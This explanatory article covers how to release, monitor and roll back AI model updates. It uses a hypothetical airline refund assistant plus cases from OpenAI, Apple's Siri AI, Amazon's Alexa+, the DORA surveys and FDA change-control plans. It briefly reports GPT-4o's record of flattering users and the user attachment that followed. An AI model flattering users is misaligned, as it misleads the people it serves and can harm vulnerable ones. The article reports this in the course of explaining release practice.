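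Companies that build on an AI product also need to know when it changes. Jethwa, quoted by LeadDev, argues that when an update goes wrong, providers should explain what changed, when, whom it affected and how they will prevent a repeat. The airline could send that explanation to everyone in a failed canary. Advance notice might make passengers more careful or quicker to complain, so the airline should give the comparison group the same notice.

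## Noticing a bad release and undoing it

Once every passenger has the new version, the airline has no comparison group and can compare this Tuesday only with earlier Tuesdays. It can restore part of the comparison by reversing the shadow run. The old version, which the airline has to keep ready anyway, receives copies of 1% of requests, and software compares the payments it proposes with those the new version makes. If the old version stops working, the airline will also find out before it has to switch back.

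### What to watch

| Signal | When it arrives | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Evals run on the live system | Within the hour | They cover only the cases in the suite |
| Corrections, such as "no, the return flight" | During the conversation | A confusing web page can cause them too |
| Hand-overs to staff | During the conversation | Storms and strikes increase them |
| Outcome checks | Overnight for most payments | They miss errors that the booking records share |
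| Complaints | At once for rudeness, after days for a missing refund | Most people never complain |

Anthropic's example test script for Claude Code runs after each change and every night at 2 a.m. The nightly run is especially useful to a company that rents its model, because the provider's servers can change even when the company has changed nothing. The airline's live tests should take the same route as passengers' messages, at both busy and quiet hours, using made-up bookings that the payment system refuses to pay. If an alarm goes off by chance one night in 40, it will give about nine false alarms a year, so the software should repeat a failed run before it alerts anyone.

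Outcome checks test more directly what matters, which is whether the right passenger got the right amount. Any check that takes a second, such as matching the recipient to the booking, should run before the payment and block it if the check fails. Slower checks have to come afterwards. Staff can audit a random sample, but if they read 200 refunds a day and 0.1% are wrong, they will find an error about every five days.

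The airline can check all 10,000 refunds overnight by comparing settled payments with bookings. Suppose this check normally finds ten wrong refunds. If errors are rare and independent, their count follows a Poisson distribution, and 20 or more would occur by chance about once in 290 days, so 20 is a reasonable alarm level. If an update doubled the error rate, the count would have a 53% chance of reaching that level on the first day and 78% within two days. The alarm level has to rise with the number of refunds, because otherwise a storm that tripled the requests would set off the alarm even if the error rate hadn't changed.

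A rise or fall in hand-overs is ambiguous. A fall, for example, could mean that the assistant solves more problems itself or that it has stopped recognising emergencies. The airline therefore counts confirmed emergencies separately. With an average of 20 a day, a count of ten or fewer happens by chance on about 1% of days. If the new version missed half of all emergencies, the count would fall that low on 58% of days, so the airline would probably notice within two days, after about 20 people had failed to reach a human. If it missed a tenth, the airline would need more than a month of counts to notice. A better method is to send a different invented emergency through the live system every hour, routed to a test queue. A version that misses a tenth of these has a 92% chance of missing at least one in a day.

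Corrections are the most common signal. If 4% of 100,000 daily conversations normally contain one, that is 4,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 62, so 300 extra would stand out, though the release may not have caused them. Corrections also make good test cases, because the passenger has often supplied the right answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model performs in cases that users flagged.

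### Why complaints are hard to read

Users regularly report that a model has got worse since its launch, and some of them are right. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the head of OpenAI's Codex acknowledged two bugs that had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours, and declared them fixed the next day. On another occasion, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's default thinking time because people disliked waiting. It also accidentally reduced the longer, optional setting, which it restored the following month after users pointed out the drop.

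Other complaints come from bad luck. If 100,000 programmers each give a coding agent ten tasks a week, and its failure rate stays at one in ten, about 7,000 of them will have three or more failures in any given week. Many of those people had a better week before, so they will reasonably suspect that something changed, while people having a lucky week won't post about it. Programmers may also try harder tasks as they come to trust a tool. Accuracy can also fall in a very long conversation, and starting a new one often helps.

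Complaints about GPT-6 Astra began within days of its release in September 2026. According to *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, users in China were the worst affected, and many believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. OpenAI released a new version of its app, which some users said reduced the problem but didn't end it. The evidence is thin because the article relies on forum posts and doesn't quote OpenAI.

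The article also describes a website for checking which model has answered. The user gives the model three challenges and pastes the answers into the site, which compares them with each model's patterns in making up "random" numbers. This might reveal that one model has been swapped for another, but it can't show whether the answers have got worse.

快科技 says some complaints of this kind follow every new model. If so, a developer learns very little from seeing them, and can interpret their number only by comparing it with the number received over the same number of days after earlier releases.

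Users discussing the same model may be using different products. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI cut unnecessary detail from that model's answers in ChatGPT in August 2026 but left it unchanged in ChatGPT Work and Codex, so two people could truthfully disagree that month about whether the model had changed. A complaint can also be ambiguous when two events coincide. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). That same morning, it ran short of servers for GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). A user who complained that day that ChatGPT had got worse could have meant the new style or the effects of the server shortage.

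If the passenger agrees, the airline can make complaints easier to use by automatically recording the version, time and conversation with each one. Ten complaints about resumed conversations are more useful to engineers than 100 saying that the assistant has become stupid, because they point to something engineers can test. Engineers can run the same request several times on both versions. Even if it works every time, the passenger may still be right, since the faults that took Anthropic weeks to diagnose in 2025 affected only some requests.

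### A rollback, step by step

Suppose an update goes to everyone on Monday morning and wrong refunds jump from 10 a day to 100. The overnight comparison triggers an alarm early on Tuesday. The airline set the alarm level before the release, so staff don't have to debate whether 100 is too many.

The engineer on duty may start the rollback alone. Releasing a version requires evidence, but returning to the one that passengers used last week should require much less, because an unnecessary rollback usually loses only a few days of improvements. She first stops the assistant from paying refunds. It still takes the requests and tells passengers to expect an answer by the evening. This prevents about four wrong payments an hour, and most refunds can wait. She also checks that emergencies are still reaching staff, because those need an immediate response.

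She then restores the old model, prompt, harness and settings together, because restoring the model alone would create an untested combination. But the current fare rules have to stay in place, or the old version would apply last month's refund policy. The old version has been answering copied requests under the current rules, so the airline already knows it can handle those rules.

The old version has only enough servers to handle those copies, which are 1% of the traffic, so she can't move every passenger to it at once. She moves 10%, then half, then everyone, as more servers become ready. If the airline rents its model, it needs an agreement with the provider that the old version can take the full load at short notice.

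A hurried change of capacity can go wrong, as it did at OpenAI in February. For 105 minutes, paying ChatGPT users saw more errors because demand exceeded what one group of GPT-5.2 servers could handle. OpenAI turned some requests away, moved capacity from elsewhere and started more servers. Some of the capacity it moved was incompatible, and the adjustments briefly affected users of another plan, ChatGPT Go. Rehearsing on a quiet night would let the airline find such a mismatch before a real shortage.

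Conversations that began on the new version need separate treatment, because the old version reads their earlier messages as part of its input. If the new version wrote "your refund has been approved", the old one may carry on as if that were true. It is safest to restart any conversation about money and look up the booking again. The assistant's memory, meaning the notes it saves about a passenger for later conversations, can carry over the same kind of error. The airline should label each note with the version that wrote it, so staff can remove the doubtful ones without erasing everything. It should also avoid changing the format of these notes until it is sure it won't need the old version, which may be unable to read the new format.

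None of this recovers money or seats. The airline's logs should show which version took each action, so staff can list and check all of Monday's refunds and cancellations. They first pay the passengers who are still owed money, and later try to recover money from people who were refunded by mistake. If the assistant cancelled a booking and the airline has resold the seat, staff have to find the passenger another flight.

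The staff in this example can correct ten wrong refunds a day, which is as many as the old version makes, so the backlog of 90 extra errors from Monday will never shrink unless the airline brings in more people. A recovery plan therefore needs extra staff to clear the backlog, as well as spare servers.

### Editing the prompt or restoring the model

Editing a prompt is faster than rolling back a model. It can take effect in minutes and needs no extra servers, which is why OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt first in April 2025 and restored the older model over the following day. Removing a faulty line from the prompt undoes a problem caused by that line, but if the fault is in the model, adding an instruction only counteracts it without removing it.

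How well that works depends on the fault. An instruction can probably stop an assistant from using too many exclamation marks, but it can't restore an ability the model lost in training. Instructions also aren't dependable enough for payments. If the airline told the assistant to stop refunding family bookings and this prevented 80% of the wrong refunds, 20 a day would remain, twice the limit. A block in the payment software is better because the model can't bypass it.

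An emergency edit can also cause new problems, as Claude Code's word limit did despite weeks of testing. The old model's faults are at least familiar, but restoring it means giving up whatever the update improved. For the airline, a prompt edit makes sense as a stopgap in the first few hours of a serious fault, or as the full fix for a trivial one.

### Building on someone else's model

A business that rents its model can keep its old prompt and harness for years, but the old model is available only while the provider offers it. Before relying on that model for a rollback, the business needs to know what the provider may change and when it will withdraw the model.

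The first thing to check is the model name the product uses. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 refers to one fixed version, often called a snapshot, while a name such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest moves to each new version as it comes out. According to The Decoder, developers could get February's update to GPT-5.2 Instant through that second name. A business that used it would have changed models that day without editing its own code.

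Developers have long disputed whether fixed model versions stay unchanged. In June 2023, amid complaints that OpenAI's models were getting worse, Willison (2023) quoted the company's position that the models in its API, which other companies' software uses to access them, were static. He noted that this didn't cover ChatGPT.

A month later, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly judged whether numbers were prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

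Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime. By their account, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the scores reflected a change in the model's usual answer more than a loss of ability. They also found that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the study counted as a failure whether or not the code inside was correct. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that weren't prime, and the score still fell from 84% to 51%.

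The critics were right that the first results didn't measure ability. But if a business's software passed GPT-4's code straight to another program, it would have broken, even if the code was as good as before. The March and June versions had separate dated names, so the study didn't show OpenAI changing a model in secret. A developer who had pinned the March version could have avoided the change until OpenAI withdrew that version.

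The suspicion persisted after the study. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), one participant maintained that dated models kept changing, while another insisted that they were static and that any change would be a bug. In June 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that the company never silently changes a model in the API and releases any changed model under a new name. The name chatgpt-4o-latest was an explicit exception.

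OpenAI treats ChatGPT differently. When o4-mini came out in April 2025, it replaced o3-mini in ChatGPT, but developers could keep using o3-mini, test both and switch when they liked, according to an OpenAI employee posting as tedsanders. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's prompt, tools or default thinking time without changing the model's name, and it doesn't list every small change in its release notes.

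A promise to keep the model fixed also doesn't cover the software that runs it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the code that performs the model's calculations on its servers, and that better load balancing had cut costs. There is no sign that these changes made the answers worse, but Anthropic's faults of 2025 arose in the same kind of software. A provider's first notice of a problem may contain little that customers can use. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice of October 27, listed three API services as affected. Eight minutes after it appeared, the only explanation was that OpenAI was investigating a potential issue. A customer with its own live tests could at least check whether its critical functions still worked.

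Even when the airline plans a move to a new model, it has to run its whole test suite on that model and expect to adjust the prompt. OpenAI's API documentation warns that the same prompt may work differently from one dated version of GPT-4o to the next. Release notes can't list every difference in advance. In remarks quoted by Willison (2024), Sanders said that training a model can be "more discovery than invention" and that OpenAI didn't want to give false confidence with a shallow description.

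The old model's retirement date sets the deadline for this work. When GPT-5.1 Pro arrived in ChatGPT in November 2025, OpenAI said it would keep GPT-5 Pro for another 90 days. Willison (2025) called this a pretty fast cycle for a model only three months old. With the same notice, the airline would have about 13 weeks. Its staff trial, volunteers, canary and A/B test take six weeks in total, and the shadow run and wider release might take another week. That leaves six weeks to adapt the prompt and fix whatever the tests find, and a fault found during the A/B test would use up most of that time. The airline should aim to finish several weeks before the deadline, because it can't roll back to the old model once that model is retired.

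### When users want the old version back

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users no such notice when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the menu the same day. The complaints that followed had two main causes, which users couldn't easily tell apart. First, ChatGPT now automatically chose a model for each request, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access as Enterprise Demand Soars* reports that a bug in this process sent some requests to weaker models. Second, some people found GPT-5 cold even when it worked as intended.

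The bug was an ordinary fault that OpenAI could fix. The coldness was harder to classify, because OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. People who used ChatGPT mainly for company used it because of GPT-4o's manner, so removing that manner broke a critical function for them. Meanwhile, according to Particle.news, API use of GPT-5 doubled in a week as companies adopted it for programming and other complex work. Anyone watching only that figure would have considered the launch a success.

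OpenAI kept GPT-5 and restored GPT-4o for paying users. It also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Softens GPT-5 After Backlash*. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had mishandled the rollout and said it had learned a lesson from switching so many users at once. A canary would probably have revealed both problems while they affected far fewer people.

Offering both models let people who preferred GPT-5 keep it, which a full rollback wouldn't have done. But OpenAI had to run another model, free users got no choice, and the people most attached to GPT-4o could return to a model with a record of flattering users. Losing a model hurts people who are attached to it, even if it wasn't good for them. A developer can take that loss seriously by announcing a retirement date, keeping both versions available until then, and letting people adjust the new one's tone.

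OpenAI later moved in that direction. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that is still a great many people given ChatGPT's size. It then withdrew GPT-5.2 on June 12, 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

Some users became attached to the newer models too. *Please don't retire GPT-5.1 Thinking* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a small, informal test using a rough note from September 2025. The note was deliberately vague so that the model could choose a direction. A single note can't show whether a worse answer reflects a real decline or chance, but it tests how a model handles a half-formed idea, which questions with fixed answers would miss.

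## Deciding whether to ship early or wait

Releasing early is less risky if the airline can quickly notice and undo a bad release. But while the airline waits, passengers go without the improvement. To weigh releasing early against waiting, the airline has to estimate the chance of a serious regression, the harm it would do each day, how many days it would go unnoticed, the share of passengers it would reach, and the benefit lost by waiting.

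### A worked comparison

Suppose the airline measures harm and benefit in units, where one unit is the harm of one muddled answer about baggage. For every 1,000 conversations, a good update gains 1 unit and a bad one loses 50. That loss could mean 2.5 extra wrong refunds, since a wrong refund counts as 20 units on the harm scale from the section on building tests. Developers can misjudge such values, as Anthropic did when it gave up some of Claude Code's quality for speed.

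The airline handles 100,000 conversations a day. An update that reaches everyone gains 100 units a day if it's good and loses 5,000 a day if it's bad. If the airline releases the update to everyone at once, it takes three days to find a fault. If it starts with a 5% canary, it runs the canary for five days and finds the fault in that time.

| Choice | Gain over five days if the update is good | Loss if the update is bad |
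|---|---|---|
| Full release | 500 | 15,000 |
| 5% canary | 25 | 1,250 |

By choosing the canary, the airline gives up 475 units if the update is good and avoids 13,750 units of harm if it's bad. If *p* is the chance that the update is bad, the canary is the better choice when

p × 13,750 > (1 − p) × 475.

That is true when *p* is above 475/14,225, or about 3.3%.

The airline can estimate *p* from its own history. If it had to roll back three of its last 60 releases, its best estimate is 5%, but with so few failures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Using a canary is still safer, because it would lose about 330 units per release on average if the true figure is 1%, whereas skipping it would lose about 1,500 if the true figure is 14%.

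The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Canary is better when the chance of a bad update exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| A bad update does ten times as much harm | 0.3% |
| Staff can repair four-fifths of the harm | 15% |
| After a full release, staff find the fault in one day | 11% |
| The canary misses half of all faults, which then reach everyone for three days | 7% |
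| A good update gains five times as much | 15% |

A full release would do the same harm as the canary, 1,250 units, if staff could find a fault within six hours. This can happen when detection depends only on the number of failed refunds.

The airline could also test the update for another week. Suppose one update in ten is bad and the extra week would find half of those. The delay loses 630 units on average. It prevents an average loss of 750 units if the airline would otherwise release to everyone at once, but only about 60 if it would use a canary. With a canary, the delay is hard to justify unless failures are very harmful. If a bad update did ten times as much harm, the extra week would roughly break even.

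This calculation can give a badly wrong answer when harm is irreversible. Counting a missed emergency as 20,000 units implies that the airline should accept one in exchange for slightly more than 20,000 clearer baggage answers, and few passengers would agree to that. The airline should therefore apply its failure limits first, then use this calculation to compare only the choices that meet them.

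The calculation also assumes that the harm ends with the rollback, but people may stay away long after the fault is gone. If a bad release led 100 passengers a day to phone instead for a year, and each call counted as one unit of harm, the lost trust would add 36,500 units to the 15,000 of direct harm. A canary may not prevent this loss of trust, since a widely shared story about a cancelled honeymoon can put off people who never had the new version.

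### Apple holds back its new Siri

In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a version of its voice assistant Siri that could search a user's messages and email and take actions in apps. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said that Apple had a first version working at the time and expected to deliver it by December, or by spring at the latest (Ulanoff, 2025, *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*). Engineers spent months improving it before concluding that its design couldn't reach the quality customers expected. In spring 2025, Apple announced a delay and moved to a second design, which built on the first.

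Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes journalist Mark Gurman's report on a leaked internal meeting. An Apple manager named Walker told staff that the technology worked properly only "two-thirds to 80% of the time". He added that competitors might have launched it in that state or worse. Willison considers such a failure rate unacceptable in a consumer product.

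Whether a success rate is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. If a request succeeds with probability *q*, the feature does more good than harm as long as a failure does less than *q*/(1 − *q*) times as much harm as a success does good. That ratio is 2 at a success rate of two-thirds and 4 at 80%. One of Apple's examples was finding a podcast that a friend had sent. A user who gets the wrong podcast loses a few seconds and can look for the right one by hand, so even the lower rate might be good enough. Sending a private message to the wrong person could easily do more than four times as much harm as sending it correctly does good. Willison's judgement therefore seems right for actions but too strict for searches whose results people can check at a glance.

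Delaying the AI upgrade to Siri was expensive for Apple, though the exact cost is unknown. Liedtke (2025), in *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI*, reports that by June 2025 Apple's shares had fallen 20% that year, erasing about $750 billion in market value. He also attributes the fall to tariffs and to court cases that threatened Apple's revenue, so it doesn't measure the cost of the delay alone. Some of the embarrassment came from announcing the feature too early. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said the company wouldn't give another date until the new version was good enough. That removes one source of pressure to ship early, because a company loses more by waiting if it has publicly promised a date.

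Apple (2026) introduced the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June 2026. Developers could test it at once, and everyone else would get it later in the year as a beta, meaning unfinished software. On September 14, AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) reported that users could get Siri AI but had to join a queue first. A week later, Wankhede (2026) reported in *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* that the waitlist was slowing the rollout. Quality was one cause of delay. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed another, the EU's Digital Markets Act, for keeping Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU.

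People who tried the early test versions of Siri AI were mostly positive. A reviewer for Cult of Mac (2026) repeated Apple's demonstrations with his own questions and found that nearly all worked as well as Apple's examples. RedShark News' *Siri AI reaction* calls it "two years late, but finally functional". Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* describes it as pretty reliable for everyday tasks but says it often stumbled on follow-up questions. Gizmodo reports several crashes and a request for family photos that produced a caption above an empty black space. In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, one person got an error message every time they asked for the date of the next Friday the 13th.

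### Amazon releases Alexa+ in waves

In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its Alexa assistant built on large language models, and began releasing it to customers in March. Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed* reports that the assistant worked only on devices with screens and couldn't yet order takeaways through Grubhub or make up stories for children. Amazon released the parts it considered ready and held back the missing features, which it said did not meet its standards for public release.

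More than 100,000 people had Alexa+ by early May, according to *Alexa+ reaches 100,000 users but misses key features* (Gülen, 2025). Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, said in TechRadar's *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+* that the expansion was slow because hundreds of millions of customers would be moving from an assistant they already used, and Amazon wanted to "work out every kink" first.

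Some of Alexa+'s early problems were in functions people relied on. 9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* quotes the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who found Alexa+ "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks". For example, it ignored requests to cancel alarms. Futurism quotes Roose calling setting and cancelling alarms a "core thing that I use this product for". For him, this was a regression in a critical function, however much better Alexa+ had become at conversation.

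Other people gained a lot. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025) describes reviewer Daniel Wroclawski's several weeks with Alexa+ at home. The old Alexa regularly failed to understand his five-year-old son, who says "um" and repeats words, while Alexa+ understood him almost every time. It could also carry out several commands at once. But it got both addresses wrong when Wroclawski ordered an Uber, gave the wrong day for a snowstorm, and for weeks didn't recognise his motorised kitchen curtain, which Siri could control without trouble.

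Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people had joined the early-access programme and that customers used Alexa+ more than twice as much as the old version. Complaints continued in March, when 9to5Mac quoted a *Wired* reviewer who had used Alexa+ for over a month and concluded that it "simply doesn't work well".

Amazon had also begun switching Prime members to Alexa+ automatically. According to EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*, customers received a brief notification and didn't have to do anything. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* found that the strongest objections were to the lack of a clear choice, more than to the price or features. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* explains that customers can cancel by saying "End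 Alexa+" and that the device returns to the original Alexa when the Alexa+ benefits end.

### What the two cases can show

Reviewers liked the early Siri AI better than the early Alexa+, but that doesn't show Apple was right to wait. Apple had more than an extra year, during which language models in general improved a great deal. The two assistants also do different jobs, and the reviewers picked their own requests. Their impressions of Siri AI can't be compared with the success rate of two-thirds to 80% from 2025, and they are based on test versions, not the one released to the public in September.

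The evidence for Amazon's choice is no stronger. Doubled use could mean that Alexa+ is more helpful, but use also rises when people have to repeat their requests. TechRadar's *Alexa+ is now available for free to everyone in the US* suggests that the assistant's talkativeness might explain part of the increase. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) reports Amazon's statement that customers complete three times as many purchases with Alexa+, but this doesn't show whether alarms work. The complaints have the opposite bias, since people whose alarms work rarely post about it on Reddit. TechRadar's own testers were mostly impressed.

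A better measure would be how often each version of Alexa rang an alarm on time and stopped it when asked. Amazon could collect this for homes it had switched and similar homes it hadn't yet.

The risk to existing users differed between the two cases, and that matters more than the dates. Apple's delay took nothing away from people because it only withheld new abilities, and they could keep using the old Siri. Amazon was replacing an assistant that already handled alarms and lights, so its customers could lose those functions. It reduced that risk by starting with people who had asked for access and letting them return to the old version. Switching people automatically while there were still complaints about basic tasks is harder to defend, because many of the people switched had never shown interest in the new features.

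### Error budgets

A team can settle some of these arguments in advance with an error budget, an idea that Google's site reliability engineers popularised for ordinary software. The team agrees on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over any 30 days, and the remaining 0.1% is its budget for failure. While any of the budget is left, the team may release as often as it likes. Once the budget is used up, the team releases only fixes until enough old failures fall outside the 30-day window. If the target is for uptime instead, 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime every 30 days.

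Developers and the people who keep the service running then have less to argue about. Developers have a reason to avoid careless releases, which bring the freeze closer. A team that never comes near its budget can probably move faster.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong answers. The airline's limit of 0.1% allows 300 wrong refunds in 30 days. The current assistant already makes about ten a day, so ordinary operation uses the whole budget and the airline could release nothing except fixes. It needs an assistant that stays well below the limit. At six a day, it would have 120 wrong refunds a month to spare. A faulty update that raised the number to 100 a day would use those up in about 31 hours after a full release, but would take about 25 days in a 5% canary, so the budget gives teams a reason to release in stages.

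Wrong answers are harder to count than outages. The airline can count wrong refunds with its overnight comparison of payments and bookings, but it has to sample baggage answers. If staff grade 200 random answers a day and 4% are muddled, after 30 days the airline knows the rate to within about half a percentage point. That is precise enough to enforce a budget of 5%, but probably not to show which of the month's releases used most of it.

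Each critical function needs its own budget, just as it needs its own failure limit, but budgets don't suit emergencies. With 600 emergencies a month, a 0.1% budget would allow 0.6 missed emergencies, which is less than one, so a single miss should stop releases until somebody has explained it. A business that rents its model can use up its budget because of a change on the provider's servers, so it should find out what caused the failures before it blames its own developers.

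### Speed and stability in the DORA surveys

The choice between shipping early and waiting depends heavily on how often releases go wrong, and AI coding tools may be changing how often that happens. DORA, a research group within Google Cloud, has studied how teams build and release software for more than a decade. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted from June 13 to July 21, 2025, and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

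DORA measures throughput by how long a change takes to reach users, how often a team deploys, and how quickly it recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the change fail rate, which is the share of deployments that need immediate repair, and the rework rate, which is the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

In 2024, DORA found that teams using more AI had lower throughput and more instability. In 2025, teams using more AI had higher throughput but still had more instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to the speed, but the systems around them can't yet manage it safely. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

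This survey can't establish that AI caused the instability, because teams under heavy pressure may both use more AI and release more faults. Since 95% of those surveyed use AI, it mostly compares heavier users with lighter ones. It also relies on people's own reports and covers software in general, not just AI products.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* adds measurements from the company's own customers. Developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. Faros AI sells software that tracks such measures, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Still, its figures suggest that AI could strain a release process by giving the same people nearly twice as many changes to check.

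*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, a blog post by 7ynk3r (2026), summarises a DORA report on the financial return from AI. According to the post, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60% and incidents per pull request rose by 242%. The two figures can describe the same teams only if their pull requests fell by more than half, which would contradict the finding that AI increases output. They probably come from different groups or different measures, and neither should carry much weight.

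The same report's financial model assumes that the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team also doubled its releases from 20 to 40 a month, its failed releases would rise from one a month to 2.4. Both fail rates are above the airline's break-even point of 3.3%, although many failed deployments do less harm than the bad update in that example.

### When waiting is worth it

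Releasing more often can also be safer. In his foreword to the 2025 report, the researcher Gene Kim recalls that DORA's early work linked reliability to smaller and far more frequent deployments. Holding changes back tends to produce large bundles. If each of four changes has a 5% chance of a serious fault, a bundle of all four has a 19% chance of containing at least one, and if it does, engineers have to work out which change caused it.

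Real use also exposes faults that no test would have found. Amazon couldn't have tried every combination of lights, curtains and speech habits in tens of millions of homes. Delay also does harm. If an update would prevent five wrong refunds a day, holding it for three weeks leads to 105 more. If Amazon had waited until its alarms were perfect, Wroclawski's son would have spent longer with an assistant that couldn't understand him.

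These arguments are strongest for small updates that a company can reverse and for new features that people choose to try. They are much weaker when a release replaces something that already works, because people who depend on the old version didn't choose to test the new one. If the update breaks their alarm, for example, they may not find out until they oversleep.

Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to test or repair the product, as Apple did when it rebuilt Siri on a different design. Otherwise, the update is just as likely to fail when it ships, and users have gone without any benefits in the meantime.

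For the airline, this means it can ship one part of an update early and hold back another. Suppose a new version can plan trips with several stops, which the old one can't, and also handles refunds in a new way. The airline can offer trip planning to volunteers as soon as that feature passes the release gate, with staff confirming each booking before anyone pays. It should keep the old refund process until the new one has matched it in a shadow run, even if that takes another month.

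## Release rules where a failure can injure people

The airline can choose its own limit for wrong refunds because the harm is financial and the airline can repay it. When a bad update can injure people, a government usually regulates the product too. It may review the developer's tests before a release, require a repair afterwards, or both. In the United States, the rules for medical software rely heavily on review before release, while the federal rules for driverless cars rely mostly on repairs afterwards.

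### Approving a medical update before it exists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software that reads scans or guides a medical test as a medical device, and reviews most such software before it goes on sale. A significant change normally needs another application. This rule suits a hip implant better than an AI model, which a company may want to retrain every few months.

A maker can avoid some of those applications by including a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without applying again for each one. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans on December 4, 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission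 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. A plan can accompany a 510(k) for a device similar to one already on sale, a De Novo request for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, or an application for premarket approval of the riskiest devices.

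One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It shows nurses and other staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA singled out the maker's use of a predetermined change control plan. The details below are invented, but a plan for a product of this kind might look like this:

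| Part of the plan | What the maker might write |
|---|---|
| Changes | Retrain the model on scans from more patients, and support a second brand of probe |
| Test protocol | Nurses scan 400 new patients, and heart specialists grade the pictures without knowing which version guided the nurse |
| Acceptance criterion | The 95% confidence interval for the share of usable scans lies entirely above 80% |
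| Impact | The software might approve a poor picture, so specialists also count wrongly approved ones; the maker tests both changes together as well as separately |

If 85% of the 400 scans are usable, the interval runs from 81.5% to 88.5% and the update passes. With only 100 scans, the same 85% would give an interval from 78% to 92%, and the update would fail. The maker therefore has to set both the number of patients and the pass mark in advance. If an update fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

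The impact assessment has to consider changes in combination, because updates that look harmless alone can do damage together, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

A fixed pass mark still allows bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier. If the version the FDA reviewed produced usable scans 92% of the time, later versions could fall to 85% and still pass, so the plan should also limit how far later versions can fall below the reviewed one.

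Some changes fall outside any plan. If the ultrasound maker wanted its software to diagnose heart failure as well as guide the probe, the new use would need its own application. The FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan is hardest to write for a product built on a language model from an outside provider, because the product's maker can't describe changes that the provider hasn't announced. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* says that a model update that changes a regulated product's behaviour enough may require a new assessment or a notification to the regulator. It also says that regulators' documents describe what a company must demonstrate but not how to test a feature built on a language model. The FDA can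 ask for an acceptance criterion, but the maker has to propose and defend one.

### How Waymo decides that new software is ready

Driving software does not need approval from any US federal agency before its release. Car makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes when a vehicle is found to have a safety defect. States can add their own rules, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

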